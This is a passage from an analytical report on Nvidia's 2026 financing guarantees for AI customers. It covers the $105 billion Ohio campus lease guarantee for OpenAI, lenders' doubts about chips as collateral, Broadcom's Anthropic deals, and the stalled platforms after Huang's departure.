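On 17 August, a week after announcing the platforms, Nvidia (2026) disclosed a much firmer promise to guarantee part of OpenAI's payments at SB Energy's planned campus in Pike County, Ohio. Nvidia gives this guarantee directly, outside the platforms, and it supports the site and its power supply, not the chips.

The guarantee covers leases for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment. According to Nvidia's quarterly report, SB Energy will build the campus in nine phases, each with a 20-year lease. The guarantee for each phase generally takes effect only when its lease begins, and SB Energy must first have the site ready for service. Nvidia expects the first phase in its 2029 fiscal year, which starts in early 2028. Its exposure will therefore begin at zero, rise as the data centers open and fall as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia has capped its total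 obligation at $105 billion.

Nvidia's promise covers only defined portions of OpenAI's lease and power payments. It ends when a lease ends, or earlier if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating, so Nvidia bears the risk while OpenAI's credit is weak. Nvidia has not said what rating would qualify.

If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia can take over the lease, require SB Energy to look for another tenant or start a sale. Augment writes that Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults and SB Energy then cannot rent out or sell the campus at a similar valuation. Nvidia, however, says that certain defaults by the tenant trigger its obligations, and warns that it might take on long-term leases or make substantial payments while the search for a tenant or buyer continues. Both accounts imply that Nvidia's likely loss is much smaller than $105 billion. But a default by OpenAI would probably coincide with weak demand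 for data centers, which would make it harder for SB Energy to rent out or sell the campus.

OpenAI has also agreed to reimburse Nvidia for certain losses. That promise would help Nvidia if OpenAI missed some payments and later recovered, but it would be worth far less if OpenAI went bankrupt.

In return, the campus will host only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions, which could be very valuable to Nvidia. Broadcom's first deal for Anthropic cost up to $35 billion per gigawatt. At that price, filling 4.25 gigawatts once would cost almost $150 billion. If all of that went to Nvidia at its current margin, its gross profit would be about $112 billion, slightly more than the cap on its guarantees. OpenAI would also probably replace the chips at least once during a 20-year lease.

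Nvidia (2026) also announced a $1.5 billion investment in SB Energy. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI and SoftBank had invested $1 billion in the developer months earlier. OpenAI is therefore the campus's tenant and an investor in its landlord, SB Energy. Nvidia is also an investor in SB Energy, as well as the guarantor and chip supplier.

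In July, Nvidia had been considering a guarantee of about $250 billion. In *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, Hong (2026) connects the smaller figure with concerns about artificial demand for chips. But most of the reduction may reflect Nvidia agreeing to cover less computing capacity. If the $250 billion was meant to cover all eight gigawatts that OpenAI is expected to use, a proportional guarantee for 4.25 gigawatts would be about $133 billion. On that assumption, the lower capacity accounts for about four-fifths of the drop, and better terms for Nvidia account for the rest.

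Nvidia also has an option to support roughly another 3.8 gigawatts. At the same rate, this would add about $94 billion and bring the total to nearly $200 billion. Nvidia alone decides whether to use the option, so it can limit its risk by first waiting to see whether OpenAI pays for the early phases.

If a platform later pays for chips at the campus, a single default by OpenAI could leave Nvidia owing money on both the building lease, under the Ohio guarantee, and the chips, under its residual-value support.

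### Nvidia's other commitments

Nvidia disclosed several smaller promises to customers in its August report. The report lists only the first two rows of this table as guarantees, with a combined maximum of $108.5 billion.

| Commitment | Amount | When it would cost Nvidia money |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio campus leases | Up to $105 billion | OpenAI defaults |
| Data center leases of some AI clouds | Up to $3.5 billion | An AI cloud defaults |
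| Computing capacity from AI clouds | $36 billion | The clouds cannot sell the capacity to others |
| Data center leases that Nvidia plans to pass on | About $20 billion | No other tenant takes them over |
| Residual-value support for the platforms | No amount disclosed | Not disclosed |

The $36 billion comes from the offer to AI clouds that the press reported in July. When an AI cloud buys Nvidia's systems, Nvidia agrees, typically for six years, to buy capacity that the cloud cannot sell to other customers. If another customer offers a better price, the cloud can switch the capacity from Nvidia to that customer. Nvidia is therefore likely to end up with the capacity when nobody else wants it.

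The $20 billion is for leases of about 15 years that should begin in Nvidia's 2028 and 2029 fiscal years. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, expects the company to reassign them to third parties, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia financial results for Q226 FY27*. Until it does, Nvidia bears the risk that customers will not need the buildings.

Nvidia's $108.5 billion of guarantees and the platforms' $125 billion ceiling, if fully used, would total $233.5 billion, slightly more than the $229 billion of shareholders' equity on its balance sheet at the end of July. This total is only a rough guide to Nvidia's exposure, and the amounts are not forecasts of losses. Nvidia's revenue is growing quickly and reached $115.8 billion in the quarter after July, according to the company. If the boom continues, its capacity to support customers will grow too.

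Nvidia also held $99 billion of equity investments and had committed another $25 billion. Some of these investments are in companies that buy its chips. Gains on shares, mostly unsold, made up $23.7 billion, or about 17%, of Nvidia's pre-tax income in the first half of its fiscal year.

Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, adds that customers were taking an average of 60 days to pay, up from 45, and owed Nvidia $63 billion. Tunguz sees this as help for the AI startups and neoclouds whose purchases are growing faster than the hyperscalers'. Nvidia, however, says it gave longer payment terms to certain investment-grade companies, which are financially stronger customers. The higher receivables show that Nvidia is financing its sales, but they are weak evidence that it is supporting customers who cannot pay.

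### Why critics object to circular financing

Critics worry that these arrangements reinforce one another. Nvidia's guarantee lets a customer borrow more cheaply, and the customer spends the money on Nvidia's chips. The sale increases Nvidia's revenue, which makes demand look stronger and encourages other companies to build. Higher revenue also tends to raise Nvidia's share price and the value of its stakes in AI companies, which lets it support more customers. An investor looking only at chip sales could not tell how many depended on Nvidia's credit.

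Demand can be genuine even when Nvidia supports it. A young AI cloud may have customers waiting for every chip but no credit history, and a guarantee helps it finance chips for demand that already exists. The important question is whether the people and businesses using AI will eventually pay enough to cover the rent. If a lab pays its rent mainly with investors' money, neither its payments nor Nvidia's sales show that users will.

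The other part of the objection concerns timing. If demand for computing fell and Nvidia's revenue stayed at half its July-quarter level for a year, Nvidia would lose about $144 billion of gross profit at a 75% margin, more than the entire $125 billion ceiling. The fall in sales would thus probably hurt Nvidia more than its support for the platforms, but Nvidia would have to bear both at once. Its shares in AI companies would probably lose value too.

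Nvidia would also find it hard to cut its costs quickly. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, and it warns that it may be unable to reduce such commitments if demand is lower than expected. A bank that guaranteed the same loans would lose money in a slump, but it would not also have to pay for chips it had ordered.

Debt investors had shown unease before the platforms existed. When reports of the possible $250 billion Ohio guarantee appeared in July, Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% in a morning, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*. Nvidia was reportedly considering a separate deal to finance $350 billion of chips for OpenAI. The price of credit default swaps on Nvidia's debt, which pay out if Nvidia defaults, rose more that day than on any other since active trading in them began the previous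 November.

The sharp rise suggests that investors treated a guarantee for OpenAI much like Nvidia's own debt, but because the price started low, it does not mean they expected Nvidia to go bankrupt. The Next Web's *Nvidia is pulling Wall Street into the AI buildout* describes a similarly poor reaction in the credit market to $750 billion of deals that Nvidia announced earlier in the year.

### The Federal Reserve and the telecom precedent

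According to 樊 (2026) in *美联储重磅报告*, the Federal Reserve found in its *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November that GPU makers often guarantee the residual value of chips used as collateral, and that they and the hyperscalers often invest in the same smaller companies. The Fed concluded that these larger companies could be far more exposed to a downturn than their balance-sheet liabilities suggest.

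The Fed's concern extends well beyond Nvidia. By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt related to advanced computing that year, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such debt made up about 31% of the investment-grade bonds sold by companies outside the financial sector, up from less than 6% in 2023. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that seven companies had about $3 trillion of AI commitments that did not appear as debt on their balance sheets. These include leases, contracts and guarantees, so the figure measures future obligations rather than likely losses.

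The Fed also compared data center construction with the telecom boom of the late 1990s, and thought the pace of investment might soon exceed that boom's. During that boom, equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent young telecom companies money to buy their equipment. In 1998, for example, Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a company building wireless networks for businesses.

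When investors stopped funding the young companies, many of them collapsed, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. The suppliers lost both the money they had lent and their customers. Surviving telecom companies could also buy nearly new equipment cheaply from the failed ones, which further reduced demand for new equipment. Repossessed AI chips could compete with Nvidia's new ones in the same way. If Nvidia had guaranteed the repossessed chips' resale price, it would have a strong reason to keep them off the market by finding new users for them where they were already installed.

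Nvidia is in a stronger position than those suppliers were. It generates a great deal of cash, and under the platform plan outside lenders would provide most or all of the money. A supplier that lends the full price of its equipment risks that money from the first day, while Nvidia would be paid for its chips and would pay some of that back only if a supported project failed. The hyperscalers, which provided just over half of Nvidia's data center revenue in the July quarter, are also much richer than the telecom startups were.

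But these strengths protect Nvidia better than they protect its lenders' clients. In the telecom boom, suppliers that lent directly took many of the losses. If a platform project fails and Nvidia's support is limited to 25%, insurers, pension funds and other outside investors could take most of the losses.

### How well Nvidia's reply holds up

Nvidia responds to the charge of circular financing by saying that outside investors will judge each project for themselves. According to Roytburg, Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley agreed that the arrangement eased the concern, because third parties would supply most of the capital and Nvidia's part would be limited.

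The reply is strongest when the platforms are compared with what Nvidia was reportedly considering in July. If Nvidia had lent or guaranteed the whole $350 billion for OpenAI's chips, it could have lost all of it. If the platforms financed the same chips and Nvidia supported a quarter of the cost, it could lose at most $87.5 billion. Outside investors could also refuse to fund some of the purchases, which is the kind of check critics want.

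In the same example, OpenAI's chips would use 70% of the $500 billion target, and Nvidia has not published a limit on how much can go to one customer. Having six firms lend to OpenAI would spread any losses among more investors, but it would not make OpenAI more likely to pay.

The lenders' level of care would also depend on which kind of support Nvidia meant. In the hypothetical default, lenders without support lose money if the systems sell for less than 56% of their original price. If Nvidia covers losses up to 25% of the cost, the price can fall to 31% before the lenders lose anything, so they would have little reason to care whether the systems were worth 35% or 50% of the original price.

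If Nvidia instead guarantees a resale value of 25%, lenders bear all of any moderate loss. They then have good reason to study the likely resale price, but no reason to care how far below 25% it might fall. If Nvidia bears a quarter of every loss, lenders bear 75 cents of each dollar lost, whatever the resale price. This arrangement would do most to support Nvidia's claim that lenders will judge the projects independently. It would also help customers with weak credit less than a promise to cover the first losses, because lenders would have more to fear from a default.

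Nvidia has promised to pay some of the Ohio campus's bills if OpenAI doesn't, which lowers the campus's borrowing costs. In a post quoted by The State of AI, Huang rejected the charge that the deal is circular financing: "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." That is true if everything goes to plan, but SB Energy would not need Nvidia's guarantee if lenders were confident that OpenAI would pay.

A practical test of the platforms is whether lenders will finance an AI lab or a neocloud at a reasonable rate without Nvidia's support. Lenders who do must believe that the customer will pay or that the chips will hold their value. If they lend only with that support, their decision still depends on Nvidia's credit, even though the money comes from outside investors.

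## How lenders valued the chips in September and October 2026

On 1 October 2026, Reuters reported that some banks and asset managers were asking for larger guarantees than Nvidia had outlined in August. They doubted that the chips could serve as long-term collateral and were trying to work out how long the systems would earn revenue.

### What the lenders asked for

Three bankers told Reuters that Nvidia might have to guarantee part of every deal, not just some of them. Otherwise, an investment-grade customer might have to provide enough revenue to cover the debt.

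A platform that required investment-grade customers would mostly repeat CoreWeave's March loan, which relied on Meta, and would do little for the AI labs and neoclouds that most need help. If Nvidia guaranteed 25% of every deal, its exposure would approach the $125 billion ceiling, and would exceed it if lenders negotiated a higher percentage.

The three bankers knew about the plan but were not part of the original financing group. Their doubts matter because the platforms would have to sell much of their debt to institutions outside that group. However, the bankers' employers may compete with the six firms, and any lender in a negotiation has a reason to ask for more protection than it would accept. Nvidia claims that its most specialized chips can earn revenue for a decade. Tony Trzcinka, a senior portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, said on the record that "Wall Street is much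 more conservative."

Lenders were still willing to negotiate. One of Reuters' sources said that tens of billions of dollars in loans were in preparation, probably with strong guarantees and contracts. Nvidia's spokesperson called its computing "a productive, durable and fungible asset that can support long-term financing", but added that financing structures would vary as the market developed. Those structures could include larger guarantees than Nvidia described in August.

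Nvidia hopes to create a market like the one for leased aircraft, but the bankers said investors were not ready to treat chips like aircraft. Aircraft lenders have decades of resale prices, including from several recessions, and can hire independent appraisers. Nvidia's H100 chip has been on sale for only about four years, almost all of them during a boom, so lenders have little evidence of what a large cluster would sell for in a slump.

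### How long the chips earn money

Nvidia and some lenders disagree mainly about how long the chips will keep their value. Lenders who want full repayment within five years are in effect planning for the chips to be worth nothing after that, while Nvidia argues that some will earn money for ten years.

A longer chip life would make the systems much easier to afford, because the loan could run longer. In the invented example, the vehicle owes its lenders about $2.16 billion in the first year of its five-year loan. With an eight-year loan, it would owe $1.56 billion that year, or 28% less, and could charge the AI lab a lower rent. But after five years the vehicle would still owe $3 billion, secured on five-year-old chips.

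Nvidia's main evidence that its chips have long lives is the A100, which it introduced in 2020. Nvidia wrote in August that the chip remained in commercial use six years later and that customers were still reserving capacity for several years ahead. This is good evidence that the chips last physically and that some customers still find them worth paying for. It is better evidence than a forecast because the customers are spending their own money.

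However, Nvidia kept selling A100s for several years after 2020, so many of those in use are less than six years old. A chip can also stay in use at a rent that barely covers its electricity and upkeep, which would leave little to repay a loan. To judge the A100 as collateral, a lender would need to know what share of its original price an owner could have recovered in each of those six years.

Companies' accounts give a second, less direct estimate. A company that buys a server depreciates it, spreading the cost over the years it expects to use it. Two of the largest buyers changed their estimates in early 2025. Meta lengthened the expected life of most of its servers from five years to five and a half, while Amazon shortened it from six years to five for some of its equipment, citing the faster pace of AI development. CoreWeave was using six years when it went public that March.

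These estimates cover servers that the company intends to keep, often moving them to less demanding work as they age, so they are not resale prices. A longer estimated life raises reported profit by spreading the cost over more years. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor who was then betting against Nvidia's shares, argued that large technology companies were overstating their profits in this way, because new chips appear every two or three years. But a new chip does not make the old one worthless, as the A100 shows.

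The estimates still help show what the lenders in the invented example need to believe. Suppose the $10 billion of systems lose the same amount of value every year until they are worthless.

| Life of the systems | Value after 18 months | Value after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $5 billion | Nothing |
| 4 years | $6.25 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 5 years | $7 billion | $4 billion |
| 6 years | $7.5 billion | $5 billion |
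| 10 years | $8.5 billion | $7 billion |
| *Debt still owed* | *$5.6 billion* | *$3.2 billion* |

If the systems last five years or more, they are always worth more than the debt. If they last four years, they are worth more than the debt at first but less after a little over two years. If they last three years, they are already worth $0.6 billion less than the debt after 18 months. A lender making a five-year loan therefore has to reject the shortest estimates, but it doesn't have to accept Nvidia's ten-year figure.

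Even the three-year estimate implies a higher value than lenders might recover in a bad default. In the invented example, the systems sell after 18 months for either $3.5 billion or $1.5 billion. For steady depreciation to reduce their value to $3.5 billion by then, their useful life would have to be only 2.3 years. Prices that low are more likely to result from a forced sale in a weak market, which no depreciation schedule can predict, than from ordinary aging.

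### Rents during a shortage

Nvidia also points to the rising price of renting H100s, the generation after the A100. By its figures, the price of a one-year contract rose 38%, from about $1.70 an hour per chip in October 2025 to about $2.35 in March 2026. The median on-demand price, without a long contract, rose from roughly $2.00 in October to $2.70 in June.

The increase was unusual because computing equipment normally gets cheaper with age. Both kinds of price rose, so the change affected more than one type of customer. An owner that had assumed falling rents would have earned more than it expected, and its lender would have been safer.

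Measuring from October 2025 makes the chips' record look better, though, because rents had already fallen by then. The October 2025 price was almost 80% below the 2023 peak, when a shortage pushed the scarcest short-term H100 rentals to as much as $8 an hour. That comparison exaggerates the fall, because few customers paid the peak price and short rentals cost more than one-year contracts. But rents fell even though demand for AI grew throughout those two years, because the supply of chips grew too. Lenders therefore cannot assume that only a collapse in demand would hurt them.

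One-year rents rose 38% in five months, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35, and they could also fall quickly. The vehicle in the invented example could still pay its lenders on time if a new tenant paid up to 23% less than the original rent. A return to $1.70 would be a 28% drop, which would be enough to cause it trouble.

High rents during a shortage mainly reflect what customers will pay when they cannot get anything better. A company facing a long wait for the newest chips may pay a high rent for older ones. Once newer chips are plentiful, owners of older ones have to compete on the price per unit of work. Nvidia reported in August that its newer B200 was renting for about $5.30 to $7.05 an hour. Suppose a B200 does three times the work of an H100 and the B200's rent falls to $4.50. An H100 owner could then charge no more than about $1.50 an hour, even if the chip worked as well as ever.

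The resale value would fall faster than the rent, because a buyer pays for the income left after running costs. Suppose power, space and upkeep cost $0.60 an hour for each chip. At a rent of $2.35 an hour, the owner keeps $1.75. If the rent falls 57% to $1.00, the owner keeps $0.40, which is 77% less. Buyers who expected rents to fall further would offer even less.

Owners would also be slow to take surplus chips off the market. They have already paid for the chips, so they are better off renting them out for anything above the running costs than switching them off. Rents would therefore keep falling until they approached those costs.

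The platforms could help end the shortage that supports today's rents. $500 billion would buy at least 14 gigawatts of computing capacity at the price of Broadcom's first deal for Anthropic, which was up to $35 billion per gigawatt. Demand might grow fast enough to absorb it all, but a lender that values the chips at today's rents is assuming that rents will not fall despite this new capacity and everything the hyperscalers are buying.

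The rental figures are a good reason to expect few losses while the shortage lasts. They are much weaker evidence of what lenders could recover after a default, because customers are most likely to default when computing is plentiful and cheap. The lenders' request for a guarantee was reasonable even if Nvidia is right about how long its chips will remain useful.

### Asking insurers to share the risk

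The *Financial Times* reported on 29 September that Nvidia had talked to insurers about taking on some of the risk of that guarantee, according to *Nvidia talks to insurers about loans backed by its AI chips* (Dina, 2026). The talks were at an early stage and might not lead to any deals.

One idea was to insure loans to neoclouds that pledge Nvidia chips as collateral. If the neocloud defaulted and the chips sold for less than the debt, the insurer would cover the lender's loss. Nvidia was working on a possible structure with Howden Re, a broker that helps insurers pass risks on to other insurers. Nvidia had also considered joining groups of insurers, hedge funds and asset managers that would support financing deals.

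In the August plan, insurers such as Athene would lend money by buying chip debt, whereas here they would collect a premium and pay only after a loss. An insurer that did both could lose money twice if a borrower failed.

The right premium is hard to estimate. In the hypothetical default, the lenders lose $2.1 billion if the systems sell for $3.5 billion. If one loan in ten failed like this, lenders would lose an average of $210 million per loan, or almost 0.9% a year of the outstanding balance over the five years. If the systems sold for only $1.5 billion, the annual loss would be about 1.7%. Insurers would add their costs and profit, and they would charge more because the one-in-ten failure rate is a guess.

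Such a premium could still be worth paying. CoreWeave's August loan cost 3.25 percentage points a year more than its Meta-backed one. If insurance removed most of that difference, the borrower would save money at a premium of 1.5 points but would have little reason to buy the cover at 3 points.

An insurer has one advantage over Nvidia as a guarantor because a slump in AI would not also destroy its main source of income. But insurance works best when losses are independent, as house fires usually are, and thousands of chip clusters could lose value together. Several American bond insurers had this problem after 2007, when the mortgage securities they had guaranteed failed at the same time.

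Insurers would also know less than Nvidia about what its current chips will be worth, which depends largely on when its next chips arrive and how well they perform. Nvidia gave at least one insurer depreciation data for its chips and forecasts of what computing power will be worth, according to Dina. This information is useful, but Nvidia wants the insurance to be cheap. Insurers would have more reason to trust its figures if Nvidia shared the losses with them.

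The insurance industry may be too small to cover the risk. Lee Harris, the *Financial Times*'s insurance correspondent, said that many large traditional insurers had already reached their limits for exposure to AI companies. Hedge funds and other investors could take over some of the insurers' risk. Start-ups have also begun selling "residual value insurance", which protects large chip buyers if their chips lose value faster than expected, but this protection depends on the start-ups having enough money to pay claims.

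For now, insurance seems better suited to modest loans than to AI labs' largest projects. Lambda, a neocloud in which Nvidia has invested, borrowed $917 million in August to buy Nvidia's chips and later arranged another $1 billion of private debt. An insurer could cover part of a loan that size without putting the whole company at risk. A $20 billion vehicle would need a large group of insurers, and they would all have to accept the same estimate of what the chips might be worth.

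Nvidia probably wanted outside insurers as partners because larger guarantees of its own would revive the complaints about circular financing. It was not short of money. The day before the report, it added $150 billion to its share buyback program, more than the $125 billion ceiling on its support for the platforms.

### Broadcom's $63 billion deal

Broadcom's next deal gave lenders much of the protection they had wanted Nvidia to provide. On 26 October, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley announced $63 billion of financing for Broadcom chips and networking equipment. As in June, a new special-purpose vehicle would buy the equipment and lease it to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027.

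The debt has two main layers. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the first-lien debt, which has the first claim on the collateral. It totals about $43.5 billion, or 69% of all the debt, according to two people cited in *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Blackstone alone is providing the committed part of the second-lien debt, which has the second claim.

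Broadcom promised residual-value support equal to the first-lien debt. If Anthropic defaults and the sale proceeds are less than 72.5% of the lease balance, Broadcom pays the difference, up to about $43 billion. That maximum implies a peak lease balance of roughly $60 billion, a little less than the whole financing. The June deal had the same structure but a higher percentage.

The lower percentage means investors accepted more risk. In June, they put up $5.3 billion without Broadcom's protection, about 15% of the money. In October, the unprotected part was about $19.5 billion, or 31%. Those investors will lose money if Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than Anthropic owes, so the deal is some evidence that investors will take a large risk on AI chips.

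This is limited evidence, since much of the unprotected money came from a single firm, and Blackstone was judging Anthropic as well as the chips. Anthropic filed for a potentially record-breaking share sale on the day of the announcement. A successful sale would give the company more cash to pay rent, although the filing disclosed steep losses. The lenders who supplied most of the money had a guarantee from Broadcom.

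That guarantee becomes less reassuring as Broadcom gives more like it. The two deals could cost Broadcom up to $72 billion, almost two years of operating cash flow at the rate of the first half of its fiscal year. Its exposure on the first deal may already be falling when the second reaches its peak, so it might never owe the full amount. But both guarantees depend on the same customer, Anthropic, which would probably stop paying on both leases if it stopped paying on one. KSL reported that Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that several such deals in a short time would increase its risk.

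Broadcom may also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease chips, according to Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. If that loan is separate from the two guarantees, Broadcom's total exposure to Anthropic could reach $114 billion.

### Comparing Broadcom's support with Nvidia's

The hypothetical default shows why Broadcom's 72.5% is hard to compare with Nvidia's 25%, even though it looks almost three times as generous. In this example, the vehicle still owes its lenders $5.6 billion and, for simplicity, the lease balance is the same amount.

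Under the June formula, Broadcom would guarantee 85% of the balance, or $4.76 billion, and pay the difference if the systems sold for less. It would pay $1.26 billion if they sold for $3.5 billion and $3.26 billion if they sold for $1.5 billion. The lenders would lose $0.84 billion in both cases. Under the October formula, Broadcom would guarantee $4.06 billion, and the lenders would lose $1.54 billion at either price.

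The table sets these results beside the four possible readings of Nvidia's offer and adds an extreme case in which the systems are worthless.

| Supplier's promise | Loss if systems sell for $3.5 billion | Loss if they sell for $1.5 billion | Loss if they are worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, June: 85% of the lease balance | $0.84 billion | $0.84 billion | $0.84 billion |
| Broadcom, October: 72.5% of the lease balance | $1.54 billion | $1.54 billion | $1.54 billion |
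| Nvidia: losses up to 25% of the original cost | Nothing | $1.6 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Nvidia: losses up to 25% of the debt owed | $0.7 billion | $2.7 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Nvidia: 25% of the loss | $1.575 billion | $3.075 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Nvidia: a resale value of 25% of the original cost | $2.1 billion | $3.1 billion | $3.1 billion |

Nvidia's most generous version is better for the lenders than either Broadcom formula after a moderate fall in prices. It is better than the June formula if the systems sell for more than $2.26 billion, and better than the October formula if they sell for more than $1.56 billion. Below each threshold, the corresponding Broadcom formula is better, increasingly so as the price falls.

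The percentages measure different things. Broadcom's is the minimum that lenders will recover from the sale and the guarantee together, while Nvidia's may be only a limit on what it will pay. Broadcom's formula uses what the customer still owes, so the guaranteed amount shrinks as the customer pays rent. Nvidia refers to an "opportunity" without defining it, and if its limit is tied to the original cost, that limit would not shrink.

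A fairer comparison is the share of the debt that lenders would recover if the systems were worthless. In the example, that share is 85% or 72.5% under Broadcom's formulas and between 25% and 45% under the four versions of Nvidia's. Broadcom offers more on this measure, but its advantage over Nvidia's better versions is smaller than the gap between the headline figures.

The example may understate Broadcom's support, because the lease balance in Broadcom's actual deals appears to be close to the vehicle's total financing, including the owners' equity. The owners in the example paid 20% of the original price, so a lease balance calculated the same way would be about $7 billion after 18 months. Broadcom would then guarantee $5.95 billion under the June formula, and the lenders would lose nothing. Under the October formula, Broadcom would guarantee about $5.08 billion, and the lenders would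 lose about $0.5 billion.

A fixed limit on losses appeals to lenders who do not trust any estimate of what chips will be worth. They can make the senior debt exactly as large as the guaranteed amount, as Broadcom's lenders did in October. The senior lenders then need to judge only whether Broadcom can pay, which banks and rating agencies are used to doing. Investors willing to bet on the chips can buy the junior debt and charge a higher interest rate.

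With a limit on Nvidia's payment instead, even a senior lender would have to estimate how far prices might fall. In the invented example, $4.06 billion of senior debt would be completely safe under Broadcom's October formula. Under Nvidia's most generous version, it would be safe only if the systems sold for at least $1.56 billion. A lender might think such a price very likely, but it would have to explain its forecast to a rating agency.

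Nvidia has some grounds for promising lenders less than Broadcom does. Lenders should be able to find new users for Nvidia's chips more easily than for Broadcom's custom ones. Nvidia's finances are also stronger, so lenders may be more certain of collecting the full amount it promises.

If Nvidia matched Broadcom by guaranteeing 72.5% of the full $500 billion it has in mind, it could owe up to $362.5 billion, well over its $229 billion of shareholders' equity. The guarantee would also remove most of the independence that the platforms were supposed to provide.

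## Why no deal had closed by late 2026

By mid-November, Nvidia and its prospective lenders had not agreed on the size of Nvidia's guarantees. On 18 November, 100 days after the announcement, Pitcher and colleagues reported that the platforms had deployed no capital, citing people familiar with the matter. 金融界, whose report closely follows theirs, added that the parties were still discussing the first deal secured on Nvidia's chips and did not expect to complete it before 2027.

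### Where the platforms stood

A financing plan can be going well before any capital is deployed. Most of the cash in Broadcom's June deal was due to be paid out months after investors committed it. The platforms were at an earlier stage. If 金融界 is right, they had no signed deal that was pending chip delivery.

This is more surprising because executives had indicated that many deals already in the works would count toward the target, so the firms could have reported progress quickly by closing a few. Either the deals had not closed by November, or the firms did not consider them part of the platforms.

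On 23 November, *Kevin O'Leary Says "The Bank Of Nvidia Is Closed"* (Tiarsmith, 2026) still described the $500 billion as reportedly undeployed, but added no new reporting on the platforms. Private loans can close without an announcement, so the platforms' status in early December is a little less certain. But any deal completed by then would have been ahead of the parties' own timetable.

Tiarsmith puts Nvidia's maximum exposure under guarantees at $118 billion, compared with $108.5 billion in its August report. If the two figures measure the same thing, Nvidia added $9.5 billion of guarantees while the platforms made no loans.

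The delay had not yet hurt Nvidia's total sales. On 17 November, Nvidia reported quarterly data center revenue of $107.6 billion, 110% more than a year earlier and about a fifth more than in the July quarter. However, just over half of the July quarter's data center revenue came from hyperscalers, which do not need the platforms. Strong sales to them are weak evidence that AI labs and neoclouds could pay for all the chips they wanted.

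### Kress replaces Huang

On 12 November, Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive and left the board, effective immediately. Pitcher and colleagues describe the departure as an ouster. Colette Kress became interim chief executive while remaining finance chief, and the board began looking for a permanent successor.

Huang had personally driven the financing plan, while Kress was known for caution. Two people told Reuters that Kress had pushed back as Huang took Nvidia deeper into multibillion-dollar AI investments (*Nvidia CFO Colette Kress Named Interim CEO After Challenging Huang*, 2026).

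Harvey Jones, the board's new chair, said he expected Nvidia's "customer commitments and product roadmap to continue without interruption". That should reassure anyone who already has a contract with Nvidia, such as the developer of the Ohio campus. It is less reassuring for the six firms, because their memorandums are not binding and Nvidia may choose not to support their projects.

On 17 November, the day of Nvidia's earnings call, Kress said the company was rigorously assessing future investments, commitments and guarantees and would be more careful about the deals it joined, according to 金融界. That is compatible with her August forecast that the platforms would raise over $500 billion, since the money is supposed to come from outside Nvidia. But lenders had been asking for larger guarantees, and Kress, who was now running both the company and its finances, planned to be more selective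 about giving them.

Kress might still prefer the platforms to the alternatives. Their limited, optional support could reasonably appeal more to a cautious finance chief than another guarantee as large as the one in Ohio. Nvidia's new leadership could therefore favor the plan in principle but refuse the terms needed to start it.

Some outsiders went further than Kress. Kevin O'Leary, an investor best known from the television program *Shark Tank*, wrote on 21 November that "the bank of NVIDIA is closed", and said that financing new data centers on Nvidia's balance sheet was over. His claim applies better to direct guarantees than to the platforms, which were meant to reduce the use of Nvidia's balance sheet. It is a problem for the platforms only because lenders wanted so much credit support from Nvidia.

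The value of that credit came into doubt during the same weeks. Nvidia's shares fell 23% in the week to 20 November and 43% over the month. According to Tiarsmith, Reuters reported that enforcement staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission were looking into Nvidia's accounting practices. Standard & Poor's warned that it might cut Nvidia's AA credit rating because of concerns about management and governance.

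These events damaged Nvidia's guarantees less than its share price. A lender with a guarantee needs Nvidia to have cash, and Nvidia generated $44 billion of free cash flow in the quarter, after paying for its own investments. At that rate, Nvidia could cover the $125 billion ceiling on its support for the platforms in less than nine months. Its AA rating is seven steps above the lowest investment-grade rating, so Nvidia would still be a very strong guarantor after a cut of one or two steps. The accounting inquiry does not by itself show that anything is wrong with Nvidia's accounts, but it could matter more if it found serious problems, because lenders rely on those accounts to judge Nvidia's strength.

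### The Zankore loan

A stalled loan in Indonesia offers some evidence of how banks treat a promise from Nvidia. Zankore, an AI cloud separate from the platforms, launched in August 2026 with backing from Nvidia, Nokia and two telecom companies, Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison and its parent, Ooredoo Group. *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls* (Faisal, 2026) describes Zankore's difficulties, based on Bloomberg's reporting.

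Zankore plans to run Nvidia chips in Indonesia and rent them out, mainly to American financial technology companies. Its first project would have 100 megawatts of capacity, growing to about 200 megawatts by the first half of 2027. The company wants to reach one gigawatt within three years, according to *Nvidia-backed Zankore raises a $3.1bn loan to buy Nvidia GPUs for Indonesia* (Dina, 2026).

In September, Citigroup, ING, Natixis, Qatar National Bank and United Overseas Bank underwrote a five-year loan of up to $3.1 billion. Underwriting here means committing to provide the whole loan, usually intending to sell parts of it to other lenders. This sale, called syndication, keeps any one bank from being too exposed to a single borrower. If the five banks had equal shares and sold nothing, each would hold up to $620 million of the loan.

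Dina and Tjaardstra (2026), in *Zankore secures $3.1bn loan for AI infrastructure*, both treated the money as raised. That was fair, because five large banks had agreed to provide it, but other lenders had yet to give their opinion. The banks planned to finish the sale by the end of October but still had not done so in early December.

Nvidia had promised that for six years it would buy up to 100 megawatts of any computing capacity Zankore could not sell. It has made similar promises to other AI clouds.

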